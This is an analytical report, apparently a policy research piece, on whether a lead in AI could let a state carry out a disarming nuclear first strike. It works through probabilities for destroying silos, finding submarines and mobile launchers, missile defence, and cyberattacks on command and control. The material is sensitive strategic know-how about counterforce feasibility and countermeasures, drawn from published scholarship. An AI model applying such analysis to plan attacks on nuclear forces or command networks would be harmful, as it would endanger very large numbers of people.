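Three warheads that each have an 80 per cent chance of success, and that fail independently, destroy a silo 99.2 per cent of the time. Against 200 silos, that leaves between one and two survivors on average and a 20 per cent chance of none. But the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's own summary of the article, gives a submarine-launched warhead about a 90 per cent chance of success instead of the article's 80. That raises the chance that none of the 200 silos survives from 20 to 82 per cent. The brief says only that plausible strikes could eliminate an arsenal of that size, which is true with either figure but too imprecise for a president with a threshold of 0.5 per cent.

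An attacker must also find its targets, however accurate its weapons are. Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster data processing are making mobile launchers and submarines easier to find. They add that a force that relies on hiding can go from safe to completely vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner may never find out. This supports Winter-Levy's worry that a rival might not notice a breakthrough in time to respond.

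Lieber and Press's evidence on sensing is thinner, as Ludvik (2017) pointed out in *Article Review 88*. Secrecy about modern submarines forced them to use Cold War data on Soviet boats, which can't show how vulnerable today's boats are. Their detailed analysis of mobile launchers covers the roads of North Korea, and they admit in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to countries as big as Russia and China. Ludvik still accepts the trend they describe. In a later exchange of letters, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the article's claim that the era is new, and Lieber and Press replied. Lieber and Press themselves think that rich countries can keep their forces survivable if they pay for it, and any rival worth disarming in an AI race is likely to be rich.

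### China and the importance of alert

Glaser and Fetter (2016) did the sums for China when it had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, 20 of them in silos and 25 on mobile launchers. They took each part of the force in turn:

- **Silos.** If the United States had located all of them, there was a 55 to 95 per cent chance that none of the 20 missiles would survive, and at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than one would.
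- **Submarines.** These counted for almost nothing. They were noisy, and they had to sail for nearly two weeks to get within range of the continental United States.
- **Mobile launchers.** All 25 would probably survive, provided that China sent them into the field with their warheads early in a crisis.

One missile in five would fail at launch, so 20 of the 25 would fly. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead and each interceptor had a 30 per cent chance of success, about half of the warheads, or ten, would get through. If China also used decoys and attacked the radars, most of the 20 would get through.

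Glaser and Fetter estimate that ten 200-kiloton warheads, detonated over the centres of the ten largest American cities, would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output. They estimate that the equivalent of 40 one-megaton warheads would kill about a fifth of the population. They treat these two levels of damage as the ends of the range within which damage limitation might be meaningful. They concluded that the United States of 2016 could keep the damage below the higher level but not below the lower one.

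Glaser and Fetter's result depends on China dispersing its launchers early, hiding them well, being able to fire from sites it hasn't prepared, and getting the order through after an attack on its command system. If China fails at any of these, the American position is much better. Glaser and Fetter also cite estimates from RAND for 2017. RAND expected 15 to 27 Chinese warheads to survive an American attack if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72, nearly three times as many, if the same forces were on high alert.

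Green and Long replied that damage limitation in a long arms race is far more technically plausible than Glaser and Fetter think. Much of the disagreement is about whether American surveillance could find mobile launchers despite Chinese countermeasures. Neither side doubts that a launcher is easy to destroy once found, so a breakthrough in sensing would overturn Glaser and Fetter's result, but better missiles would not.

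In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case. This looks worse for Beijing than Glaser and Fetter's result, but China's mobile force was much smaller in those years. Glaser and Fetter also think that the United States could until recently have destroyed the vast majority of China's long-range missiles.

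Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* describes China's deterrent as resting on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping the other side from being confident that a disarming strike would completely succeed. On this view, China never needed to be sure that it could retaliate, as long as its enemies couldn't rule it out. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a very similar argument, and Wu presents it as an account of how a nuclear power has actually protected itself for decades.

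The United States did not attack China in 2000 or 2010, but this is weak evidence about how much uncertainty is enough to deter an attack, because Washington had no pressing reason to attack. Wu says that the uncertainty must be high enough. Without that condition, his argument would justify any arsenal, however small. In a talk, Wu (2019) judged it highly unlikely that the United States could reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level. This is only limited reassurance, because in his own model, retaliation in 2010 was far from assured.

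### What the new silos change

None of these calculations includes the three silo complexes that satellite images revealed in 2021. According to *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025), the complexes are in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, and each could hold scores of missiles.

Glaser and Fetter put the chance of destroying all 20 of China's old silos at between 55 and 95 per cent. If the 100 or so new silos that China has already loaded are equally hard to destroy, the attacker would have to repeat that success five times, and its chance of destroying them all would fall to roughly 5 to 77 per cent. At least on the less favourable assumptions, the attacker could not count on destroying the new silos, even though silos are the easy part of the attack.

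Even so, fewer than three of the 100 missiles would survive on average. Launching on warning would make a much larger difference, because the accuracy of the American warheads would no longer matter. With the failure rate that Glaser and Fetter use, 80 of the 100 missiles would fly. The 44 American interceptors they counted, at a 30 per cent success rate, would stop about 13, and 67 would get through. Launch on warning is hard to do, because missiles fired from submarines might leave China only about 15 minutes to detect them, decide and fire. In 2016 analysts disagreed about whether China had adopted launch on warning or was still debating it.

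The most recent broad assessment is a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Studies on emerging technologies, including small satellites, machine learning and cyberweapons. Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, summarises its articles as finding that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". A commentary in War on the Rocks also concludes that Chinese and Russian forces will remain survivable enough to defeat American attempts at damage limitation. Both judgements concern states that keep up with each other's technology. A rival years behind in AI might not manage the countermeasures that these judgements assume.

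The timing of the attack in these studies may also not fit the case of an AI lead. Glaser and Fetter consider only attacks made in a severe crisis or a conventional war, because they find a surprise attack in peacetime implausible. That seems right for ordinary politics, but a leader who wanted to use a window of vulnerability might well attack in peacetime, while most of China's warheads were still in storage.

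With these illustrative numbers, the attack is more likely to work in peacetime, when a president has less reason to order it, than in a crisis. In peacetime the attacker faces about 34 deployed warheads, plus the storage sites, which it would also have to destroy. Leaving out the storage sites and using the earlier success rates of 99 and 90 per cent, q is about 3 per cent, which is above the 0.5 per cent threshold of a president who thinks waiting is safe. In a crisis the threshold might rise to 20 per cent, but by then China has brought its warheads out of storage. If that gives it 300 separate missiles, q is 26 per cent, which is still above the threshold.

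This protects China only if both sides become alarmed at the same time. A president who privately believed that losing the AI race would be as bad as a nuclear war might have the 20 per cent threshold on an ordinary day, when China's forces were at rest and q was 3 per cent, and would then strike. The sceptics' case is therefore weakest when a leader is alarmed about the long run and the rival isn't alarmed at all. China could remove this weakness by keeping more missiles armed and in the field all the time, as Russia does, though Glaser and Fetter suspect that Chinese leaders have worried more about the safety and security risks of doing so.

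### If China had the lead

If China led in AI, its first strike would be less likely to succeed than an American one, partly because it has too few warheads. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles in silos. China would need 800 warheads to send two at each, and it has about 620 in total. If it sent one at each, and its warheads matched the 80 per cent success rate that Lieber and Press give for American ones, about 80 missiles would survive even if the United States launched none on warning.

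China would also have trouble achieving surprise. It would need to take hundreds of warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles, and Glaser and Fetter think the special trains, vehicles and armed escorts used to move them probably have signatures that the United States could recognise. The United States has more than 1,700 warheads deployed on an ordinary day. Some are on submarines in the open ocean, and if China missed even one submarine, the United States could retaliate with dozens of warheads.

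Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* considers attacks in both directions between the two largest arsenals. It attributes the security of both to the same practice of hiding weapons on submarines, trucks and aircraft. If China led in AI, it would have to do more than find the American weapons, because an AI lead might give it better sensors without giving it more plutonium. To disarm the United States, it would also have to expand its arsenal severalfold or acquire non-nuclear weapons that could destroy the American ones, such as the drone swarms in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

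### The states that would still be armed

A model with two players leaves out much of what a president would have to consider, because even a perfect strike on China would leave Russia's arsenal untouched. CNAS's *Long Shadows* (2022) describes the emerging situation as a multipolar nuclear era, far more complex than the Cold War. In *Beyond Nuclear*, Krepinevich measures American forces against China and Russia together from 2025 to 2040.

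The most obvious omission from these calculations is the chance that Russia would also attack. Missiles flying from the American Midwest to China would cross Russian territory, and Russian officers would have minutes to decide whether they were the target. If the president puts the chance of a Russian attack at only 5 per cent, that is ten times the peacetime threshold, even if China cannot retaliate. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the real chance could well be lower, since Russia would be inviting its own destruction. But better sensors and interceptors aimed at China do not reduce it, because it depends on what people in Moscow believe while the missiles are in flight.

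Pimpale assumes the attacker tries to disarm both rivals at once. If each rival has 300 missiles and the attacker has a 74 per cent chance of stopping every missile from one rival, its chance of stopping every missile from both is 55 per cent. The attack would also need more warheads than the United States has deployed. Aiming three at each of 200 Chinese silos would use 600 of the roughly 1,700 deployed, leaving about 1,100 for Russia's silos, bases and launchers.

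Striking rivals one at a time has its own problem. After watching China's destruction, Russia would have strong reason to disperse its launchers, send its submarines to sea and prepare to launch on warning. Striking China first would therefore make a later strike on Russia much harder and leave the leader facing a frightened Russia on permanent alert. G in the formula is smaller than it looks, because disarming one rival doesn't make the leader's cities safe. North Korea, with a far smaller force, would presumably respond as Russia did.

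### Damage to the attacker without retaliation

Even an unanswered attack could hurt the country that launched it. During the Cold War, analysts assumed that a large attack on missile silos would kill millions of civilians through fallout, the radioactive dust that forms when an explosion near the ground sucks up soil. Prevailing westerly winds would tend to carry any fallout from China's silo fields towards its crowded east and then towards South Korea and Japan, both American allies. Lieber and Press say that improved accuracy has also made such fallout avoidable, because a more accurate warhead can be smaller and explode higher up, where it makes virtually no fallout, and still destroy the target. If they are right, a president would lose one practical reason for restraint and perhaps part of a moral one.

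The effect on climate is harder to estimate. Burning cities produce soot, which can block sunlight for years if it rises high enough. Glaser and Fetter cite research on a war in South Asia that suggests falling crop yields could put a billion people worldwide at risk of starvation.

Climate scientists disagree about how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. A group led by Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon calculated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on Indian and Pakistani cities would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the planet by more than one degree Celsius. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in more detail and found that only a small fraction of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock and Toon replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn. A committee of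 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at almost every step, from how much would burn to how farming and trade would respond.

An attack confined to the silos in the deserts of western China would probably produce much less soot than any of these scenarios, because there is little around the silos to burn. An attack that also hit ports, airfields and command posts in or near cities could produce a good deal more.

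The attacker suffers this damage whether or not anyone retaliates, so it belongs in C, what the attacker loses by striking at all. In peacetime, if crop failures and fallout harmed the leader just 1 per cent as much as retaliation would, C would rise from 5 to 15, enough to rule out even a strike that was certain to work. If waiting carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war, the same damage would lower the threshold only from about 20 to about 19 per cent.

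## Engineering studies: what AI could change and what the rival could do about it

The odds that a disarming strike would succeed depend on four things: how many submarines the attacker can find, how many missile trucks it can follow, how many warheads it can shoot down, and whether it can stop an order to retaliate from getting through. Engineers and physicists have studied all four, and most expect AI to help the attacker somewhat and the rival to cancel much of that help cheaply. Their conclusions are more convincing for existing sensors than for ones not yet invented.

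### Submarines

Sound is almost the only signal that travels far in seawater, and submarines keep getting quieter. They are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other, as a British and a French submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) estimates how long ten American attack submarines might take to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrolling 3 million square kilometres of sea near home. Its assumptions strongly favour the hunters. They know which 600,000 square kilometres each target is in, they detect anything within 10 kilometres, they never raise a false alarm, and nobody interferes with them.

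If the submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five in 63 days. But a moving submarine can enter water that the hunters have already checked, so the chance of finding it rises towards 100 per cent but never reaches it. After 60 days, the hunters have only about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five. After 180 days, they have a 95 per cent chance of having found any given submarine and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five.

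The chance of finding one submarine by day t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the number of days a full sweep takes. AI that increased sonar's detection range would shorten T. The first row below is Stefanick's case, and the others put longer ranges into the same formula.

| Range at which a hunter detects a submarine | Chance of having found all five after 60 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | about 10% | 77% |
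| 20 km | 45% | 98% |
| 40 km | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 72 km | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

A president with a 0.5 per cent threshold and two months to prepare would need sonar with about seven times the range. With six months, doubling the range gives 98 per cent. The size of the sea wouldn't then be enough to protect the submarines, so their owner would have to interfere with the search.

There are many ways to do that, partly because searching is so prone to error. A sonar computer has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine or the sea. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000, it raises 240 false alarms a day in a search for five boats. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss real submarines. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can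 lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. That limit applies to the software, so AI might still help by designing better sensors, which would produce fewer false alarms.

The rival can add to the confusion by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It can also put its own sensors in its home waters and listen for the hunters. Stefanick treats this as a race between the hunter to detect its target and the rival to detect the hunter. If the rival is three times as likely to succeed on any given day, it wins three races out of four, and the chance that the hunters win all five races is about 1 in 1,000. Stefanick expects AI to help the rival more than the hunters, because the rival can record the background noise of its own waters year-round.

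The newest study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), supports his view. It finds that AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, is the only one of the much-discussed technologies that can improve detection. Sanchez expects the gain to be incremental. According to the summary of a talk Sanchez gave at MIT, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the problems that limit detection today, and spotting submarines from space or with lasers would take advances far beyond what looks plausible.

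Each study has a weakness in its treatment of AI. Sanchez relies on algorithms described in unclassified research, and a navy with a much better one would be unlikely to publish it. Stefanick's article appeared in 2025 but passed a Pentagon security review in February 2024, so his discussion of AI is older than the publication date suggests.

Other writers are less reassuring. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that submarines and mobile missiles may become vulnerable to detection. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s as AI combines data from many sources. Stefanick points out that such sensor networks depend on communications, which the rival can jam, and that a surveillance system big enough to cover an ocean would be visible long before it was finished.

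He also considers underwater drones that would follow American submarines in relays. Each drone would have to pass its target on to another drone within signalling range, and the submarine could be anywhere. With a range of 10 kilometres and a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, that would take about 100,000 drones. Stefanick calls this impractical, which is partly a judgement about cost, and Pimpale expects AI to lower military costs a great deal. But cheaper drones wouldn't be any quieter, and the submarine could probably hear a signal that carries 10 kilometres.

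Stefanick thinks the hunters' best option is to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port, as the US Navy did with Soviet submarines during the Cold War. The navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a crisis it would want most of them for other work. It could spare more in peacetime, when, as Pimpale points out, only a handful of the rival's missile submarines would be at sea. An attacker planning a surprise would therefore have fewer submarines to follow than Stefanick's hunters do, but it would still have to follow them for weeks or months without giving itself away.

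If China led in AI, its search would be much harder because American submarines patrol an area about ten times as large. A search that takes 180 days in Stefanick's example would take about five years.

### Mobile launchers

A missile truck is easier to see than a submarine because light and radar waves pass through air. But it is hard to find because it moves around deep inside the rival's territory and spends much of its time under cover.

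AI is well suited to part of the task of finding launchers. American satellites probably already collect more pictures than analysts can look at, and because China parades its launchers through Beijing, there are plenty of images for training a system. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might cut the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. Most published models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area would require far fewer warheads.

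But software can't find a truck in a picture that no satellite took. Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample research proposal, argues that earlier writers have underrated gaps in satellite coverage, because gaps of tens of minutes would repeatedly let a launcher move tens of kilometres unseen. The proposal doesn't test this claim, but simple geometry supports it. A truck that drives at 50 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes could be anywhere in a circle of about 870 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the circle covers about 3,500, though the truck can reach only the parts it can drive on. Doubling the truck's speed enlarges the circle as much as doubling the gap, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster trucks as a countermeasure. The attacker could shorten the gaps with more satellites, so AI that made satellites cheap would probably matter more here than AI that was very good at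 reading their pictures.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, examines how remote sensing affects nuclear stability. Among the systems it studies are radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. It finds that the rival could defeat them with countermeasures that are cheap or already in its possession, and concludes that radar satellites, including future ones, are unlikely to make mobile missiles much less survivable.

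On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani drew on a later paper by MacDonald to give examples of what the rival could do. It can stretch netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night. In a crisis, it could even attack the satellites. Except for attacking satellites, none of these measures needs advanced technology, let alone advanced AI. The rival can give the leader's system more objects to check without understanding how it recognises a launcher.

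If the rival had 100 launchers and built nine dummies for each, an attacker would have to hit 1,000 targets to destroy everything that resembled a launcher. For comparison, the United States has about 1,700 deployed warheads. The attacker could use AI to pick out the real launchers. But if the AI had only a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each real launcher for a dummy, and its errors were independent, the chance that it recognised all 100 would be about 37 per cent.

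Countermeasures help only if they are in place when the attack comes. Pimpale accepts that the rival could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but notes that Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker doesn't have to track them. MacDonald's finding is reassuring only about launchers that have left their garrisons. The rival would therefore have to keep some launchers moving at all times, which would use fuel and spare parts and tire the crews, but again would not require AI.

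### Finding everything at the same moment

An attacker that can find any one submarine or launcher may be unable to find all of them at once. If it has a 90 per cent chance of locating each of five submarines, and those chances are independent, it has about a 59 per cent chance of locating all five at the same time.

A patient attacker can get round this protection. If it knows when it has lost track of a submarine, it can wait until it is tracking all five again. The mistakes that matter are therefore the ones it doesn't notice, such as following a decoy, a whale, or a chain of stray noises that happens to look like a course. Stefanick says that false tracks multiply quickly and look just like true ones.

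Suppose the attacker believes it has located five submarines and 100 launchers, and each of the 105 locations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is about 90 per cent. For that chance to reach 99.5 per cent, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 21,000. Waiting doesn't help, because the attacker can't tell which location is wrong.

The attacker must also know how many weapons there are. Stefanick lists reliable information about the number of targets first among the things that make tracking easier. If the rival has secretly built a 101st launcher, tracking the other 100 perfectly won't reveal it. Once the attacker has found every weapon, it must keep them all in view while its own missiles are in the air.

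### Missile defence

Pimpale says that missile defence, which has to stop whatever the first strike misses, is what makes the whole scheme viable.

After a missile's engines stop, its warheads coast through space for most of the flight. With no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so the rival can release many balloons as decoys with each warhead. AI might learn to tell the warheads from the balloons by their heat and radar signals. It might also predict the warheads' paths more accurately and help design lighter interceptors.

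An AI system needs examples to learn from, however, and the rival controls most of them. Winter-Levy points out that the rival has every reason to hide its decoys. It could even fly misleading decoys in its missile tests, so that any system trained on those tests would learn the wrong patterns.

Decoys may be harder to make than people used to think. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* criticises commentators who assumed for decades that Iran and North Korea could easily build them, and holds that recent experience has overturned many such assumptions. This warning is fair for poorer states but less relevant to Russia and China, the rivals that matter most here, because both have already deployed countermeasures with their nuclear missiles.

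An attacker could avoid the decoys by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning, but that takes many interceptors in orbit. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2025 report by the American Physical Society, explains that the engines burn for only a few minutes and that satellites in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so nearly all the interceptors are too far away at any given moment. The physicists estimated that it would take about 16,000 interceptors to attempt to stop ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles launched together. They considered only the threat from North Korea, and still doubted that American defences would become reliable over the next 15 years.

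Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 orbiting interceptors affordable. At the physicists' ratio, those could stop about 60 missiles launched at once. China has already loaded 100 or more missiles into its new silos, which is too many for this defence, but far fewer than 60 would survive a successful first strike. The defence could therefore be formidable after an attack on the silos. The rival can respond by fitting its missiles with faster-burning engines, which leave less time for an interception, and by launching all its surviving missiles at once.

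Winter-Levy thinks the retaliating side keeps large advantages. It can fire from unexpected directions, use hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight, attack the defence itself, or overwhelm it with decoys, which are often much cheaper than the interceptors needed to counter them. Winter-Levy recommends a paper by the physicist Laura Grego on this contest between missiles and defences.

A rival could also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile, James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He observes that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and asks why a small nuclear device should be different. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered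 torpedo, and Fearon thinks worry about American missile defences was part of the reason.

These alternatives protect a rival less well than missiles do. A torpedo takes far longer than a missile to cross an ocean. A bomb hidden abroad in peacetime could be stolen or discovered, and discovery might start the war it was meant to deter. A government would probably turn to such methods only after losing faith in its missiles, and if the leader had kept its defences secret, by then it might be too late. But the leader would also have to allow for devices it didn't know about, and interceptors would not reduce that part of q.

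### Command and control

An attacker might stop the rival from ordering a launch instead of finding its weapons. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts on land or in the air. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, because they rely on the rock above them for protection, not on secrecy.

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to affect a first strike, but also the hardest to assess. He expects it to delay retaliation rather than prevent it. Governments guard their nuclear command networks better than almost any others and run them on different software and frequencies, and some parts are not digital. An intruder would also need to stay inside for a long time. If the rival noticed, it might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Rehearsing the attack on the real network carries the same danger.

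Fearon agrees that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. His remedies are simple. The rival could "air-gap" its networks more strictly, keeping them physically disconnected from any outside network. For messages that have to go by radio, it could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

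He also notes that cyberattack can worry the attacker, because a government that relies on networked weapons can't be sure that nobody has tampered with them and may not be able to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. A disarming strike run by AI would be about the most complicated networked operation ever attempted, so the leader would worry about this at least as much as the rival would.

Even if the attacker cuts every link, it still has to worry about what the rival's forces will do when they hear nothing. Each new British prime minister writes letters of last resort for the missile submarines, and officials destroy them unopened when he or she leaves office. The attacker can't know what a letter says. If it thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the letter orders retaliation, q is 10 per cent for that submarine alone, which is twenty times the peacetime threshold.

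According to published accounts, the Soviet system Perimeter looked for evidence of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leadership. If it detected both, it passed authority to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe the system as automatic, but people who worked on it have said that the crew still had to decide. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that it still existed, but outsiders don't know how it works today. Against such a system, an attacker that cuts communications helps trigger the retaliation.

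China has traditionally kept tight central control of its nuclear weapons, so an attack on its command network might achieve more. But Beijing could loosen that control simply by ordering the change and giving commanders sealed launch instructions. This would be a serious risk, since a commander with authority to fire might mistake a broken radio for the destruction of the country. A government might therefore put off the change until it was alarmed, which an attacker working in secret would try to avoid.

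### What recent AI progress has changed

Command and control is the most exposed of the four problems, because AI has improved fastest in software, and a software attack can be launched without first building ships, satellites or interceptors.

AI systems already do a good deal of programming. Pimpale cites tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which 2026 systems handle hour-long tasks with 80 per cent accuracy. The length of task that systems can handle has been growing exponentially, and he expects systems in the early 2030s to work alone on tasks that take several days. He calls the tests somewhat saturated, so they may understate what the best systems can do.

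Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing one, so this progress probably helps attackers too. In the 80,000 Hours interview of March 2026, Rodriguez gave the unmeasured impression that AI already seemed to be having a big impact on the cyber side and would probably affect it more than the other parts of the problem.

Isolated networks can also be attacked, because they still need software and spare parts from outside. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010 even though the plant's control network wasn't connected to the internet.

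But skill at ordinary programming tasks doesn't show that an AI system could break into a nuclear command network. Military networks often use old or purpose-built equipment with no public documentation, and an AI system can't study code that it has never seen. An attacker would also have to stay hidden until the right moment, then disable many separate systems at once. If it had an 80 per cent chance of disabling each of ten systems, it would disable all ten only about one time in nine. The rival can also use AI to find and repair its own weak points, and nobody knows yet whether the attacker or the defender would gain more from AI.

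### Limits that intelligence can't remove

Some obstacles might remain however clever the attacker's AI became. Geist makes the boldest claim of this kind in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Fearon summarises it, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that AI won't be able to solve the problems of sensor fusion (combining reports from many sensors into one picture) on which a disarming strike depends.

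The number of ways to match sensor reports grows very quickly as sensors are added. If two sensors each report ten objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to match one list with the other. A third sensor raises that to about 13 trillion. Computers can still match two lists quickly by using a shortcut. For three or more lists, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

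This argument is weaker than it looks, because "in every case" includes the worst cases, and practical software usually finds a good answer without proving that it is the best one. Air traffic computers, for example, routinely combine reports from several radars. Geist's point about deception is stronger. Pilots want controllers to see their aircraft, but the rival wants to hide its launchers and can keep adding decoys until the problem is as hard as it likes. A good answer with some wrong matches also isn't enough for an attacker that needs every match to be right.

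Missing information limits an AI more firmly than missing computing power. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon give a preliminary list of the limits that computation and physics impose. Fearon builds on their list by imagining a general who tosses coins in private to choose a line of attack. In principle, a computer could predict the coins from the exact motion of the general's hand, but it can't observe that motion. A rival could choose its launchers' hiding places in the same way. The leader's AI couldn't predict where the launchers would go, though it might still see them on the road.

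Fearon's printed code tables resemble the one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of intelligence can break if the key is truly random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. The Soviet Union used such pads in the 1940s, but its clerks printed some of the pages twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. A very capable AI system would look for human errors like that one, and a large military organisation always makes some.

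Fearon also argues that complexity limits what AI can predict. He doubts, for example, that it will be able to forecast whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day months from now, because tiny unseen causes grow into large effects. Whether a particular officer turns a key or a particular valve sticks may be equally unpredictable. An AI system could estimate how often such things happen, but these arguments suggest that a president would still face some uncertainty about what would happen on the day of a strike.

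### Methods nobody has thought of

All this reasoning assumes known sensors and known countermeasures. Nets hide trucks from current cameras, and quiet machinery hides submarines from current sonar. If a large lead in AI produced a different way to detect trucks, the nets might be useless against it. Pimpale adds that a leader with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next.

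An invention that few people foresaw has shifted the odds in war before. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the bomber would always get through. Three years later British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by 1940 a chain of radar stations was guiding the country's fighters. Yet enough German bombers still got through to kill more than 40,000 civilians. Radar only had to shift the odds, but a disarming strike needs a method that hardly ever fails, which is much harder for a new invention to achieve.

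Fearon objects to arguing about unknown methods at all. He calls it "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go along. (He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a broad term for present and future AI.) If AI may do anything that physics allows, he says, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to develop such AI first would make no sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such powers.

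He is right that an unspecified threat can't help anyone choose between policies. Answering every countermeasure with "the AI would find a way round it" is not an argument. But his conclusion follows only if the unknown method is likely. A government that gives it a 2 per cent chance has good reason to spend some money on precautions, but not to bomb every laboratory. Analysts can also discuss what an unknown method would have to achieve without knowing how it works. In Stefanick's example, it would have to have the same effect as a sevenfold increase in sonar range.

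Fearon also makes some unsupported assumptions in the rival's favor. He repeats a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could put them in Lake Qinghai. No enemy submarine could follow them there, but each country would first have to build submarines beside a lake or haul them there. Asked what happens if AI can detect every smuggled bomb, he replies, "That would really be something." He may well be right that AI can't do this, but his reply gives no reason to think so.

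Governments will worry about unknown methods whatever scholars think of them, and a rival may put its forces on alert even if it can't identify the method it fears. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

The rival would be sensible to spread its warheads across several kinds of launcher, because the leader would then need several unexpected discoveries at about the same time. A new way of detecting submarines probably wouldn't reveal trucks hidden under a net, and a way of finding trucks wouldn't stop a torpedo. But nearly every weapon depends on the command network, so a single discovery there could affect them all. This gives the rival a reason to let some of its forces retaliate without orders, despite the danger of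 an accidental war.

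## Test records: what could be proved before an attack

Even if the leading state has built the sensors, missiles, interceptors and cyberweapons that a disarming strike needs, someone still has to show the president that they work. A test record with no failures is weaker evidence of this than most people expect.

### How many tests it takes

A system that fails once in 100 uses still has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests in a row, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.37. The chance of passing every test drops below 5 per cent only at the 299th. Engineers therefore say that 299 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one test fails, the requirement rises to 473 tests.

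| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Tests needed, with no failures | At four a year | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 years | 10 months |
| 0.5% | 598 | 150 years | 20 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 years | 8 years |

A president cares more about whether the next attempt will fail than about the long-run failure rate. By a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for cases where nothing is known beforehand about reliability, the chance that the next attempt fails after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2). It would therefore take 199 clean rehearsals of the entire attack to bring the chance of failure below the peacetime threshold of 0.5 per cent, but only four to bring it below the 20 per cent that a frightened president might accept. Nobody can hold even one full rehearsal, so the evidence has to come from tests of the parts.

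### Faster tests, separate tests and experience

A state whose AI ran its factories could perhaps test a missile every day, but its rival would notice. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) reports that Soviet intelligence ships used to wait in the Pacific to pick up the signals from American test missiles. Frequent tests would also turn up faults, and if fixing them took a major redesign, the earlier successes would be weaker evidence about the new version.

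Testing the attack and the defence separately saves far more trials. With 300 targets, a president with the peacetime threshold needs each target's missile to have no more than about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting through. Proving that directly would take about 180,000 trials. But if the attack misses one target in 245, the defence misses one missile in 245, and the two failures are independent, the combined rate is also about 1 in 60,000. Proving each 1-in-245 rate takes about 735 trials, so testing both takes fewer than 1,500.

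The saving disappears if the two failures share a cause. Suppose that, for one target in 1,000, an error in the leader's map both sends the warhead to the wrong place and points the defence's sensors in the wrong direction. Both systems could still have passed every test, because neither set of tests used the real map. The chance that at least one of the 300 missiles gets through would then be about 26 per cent.

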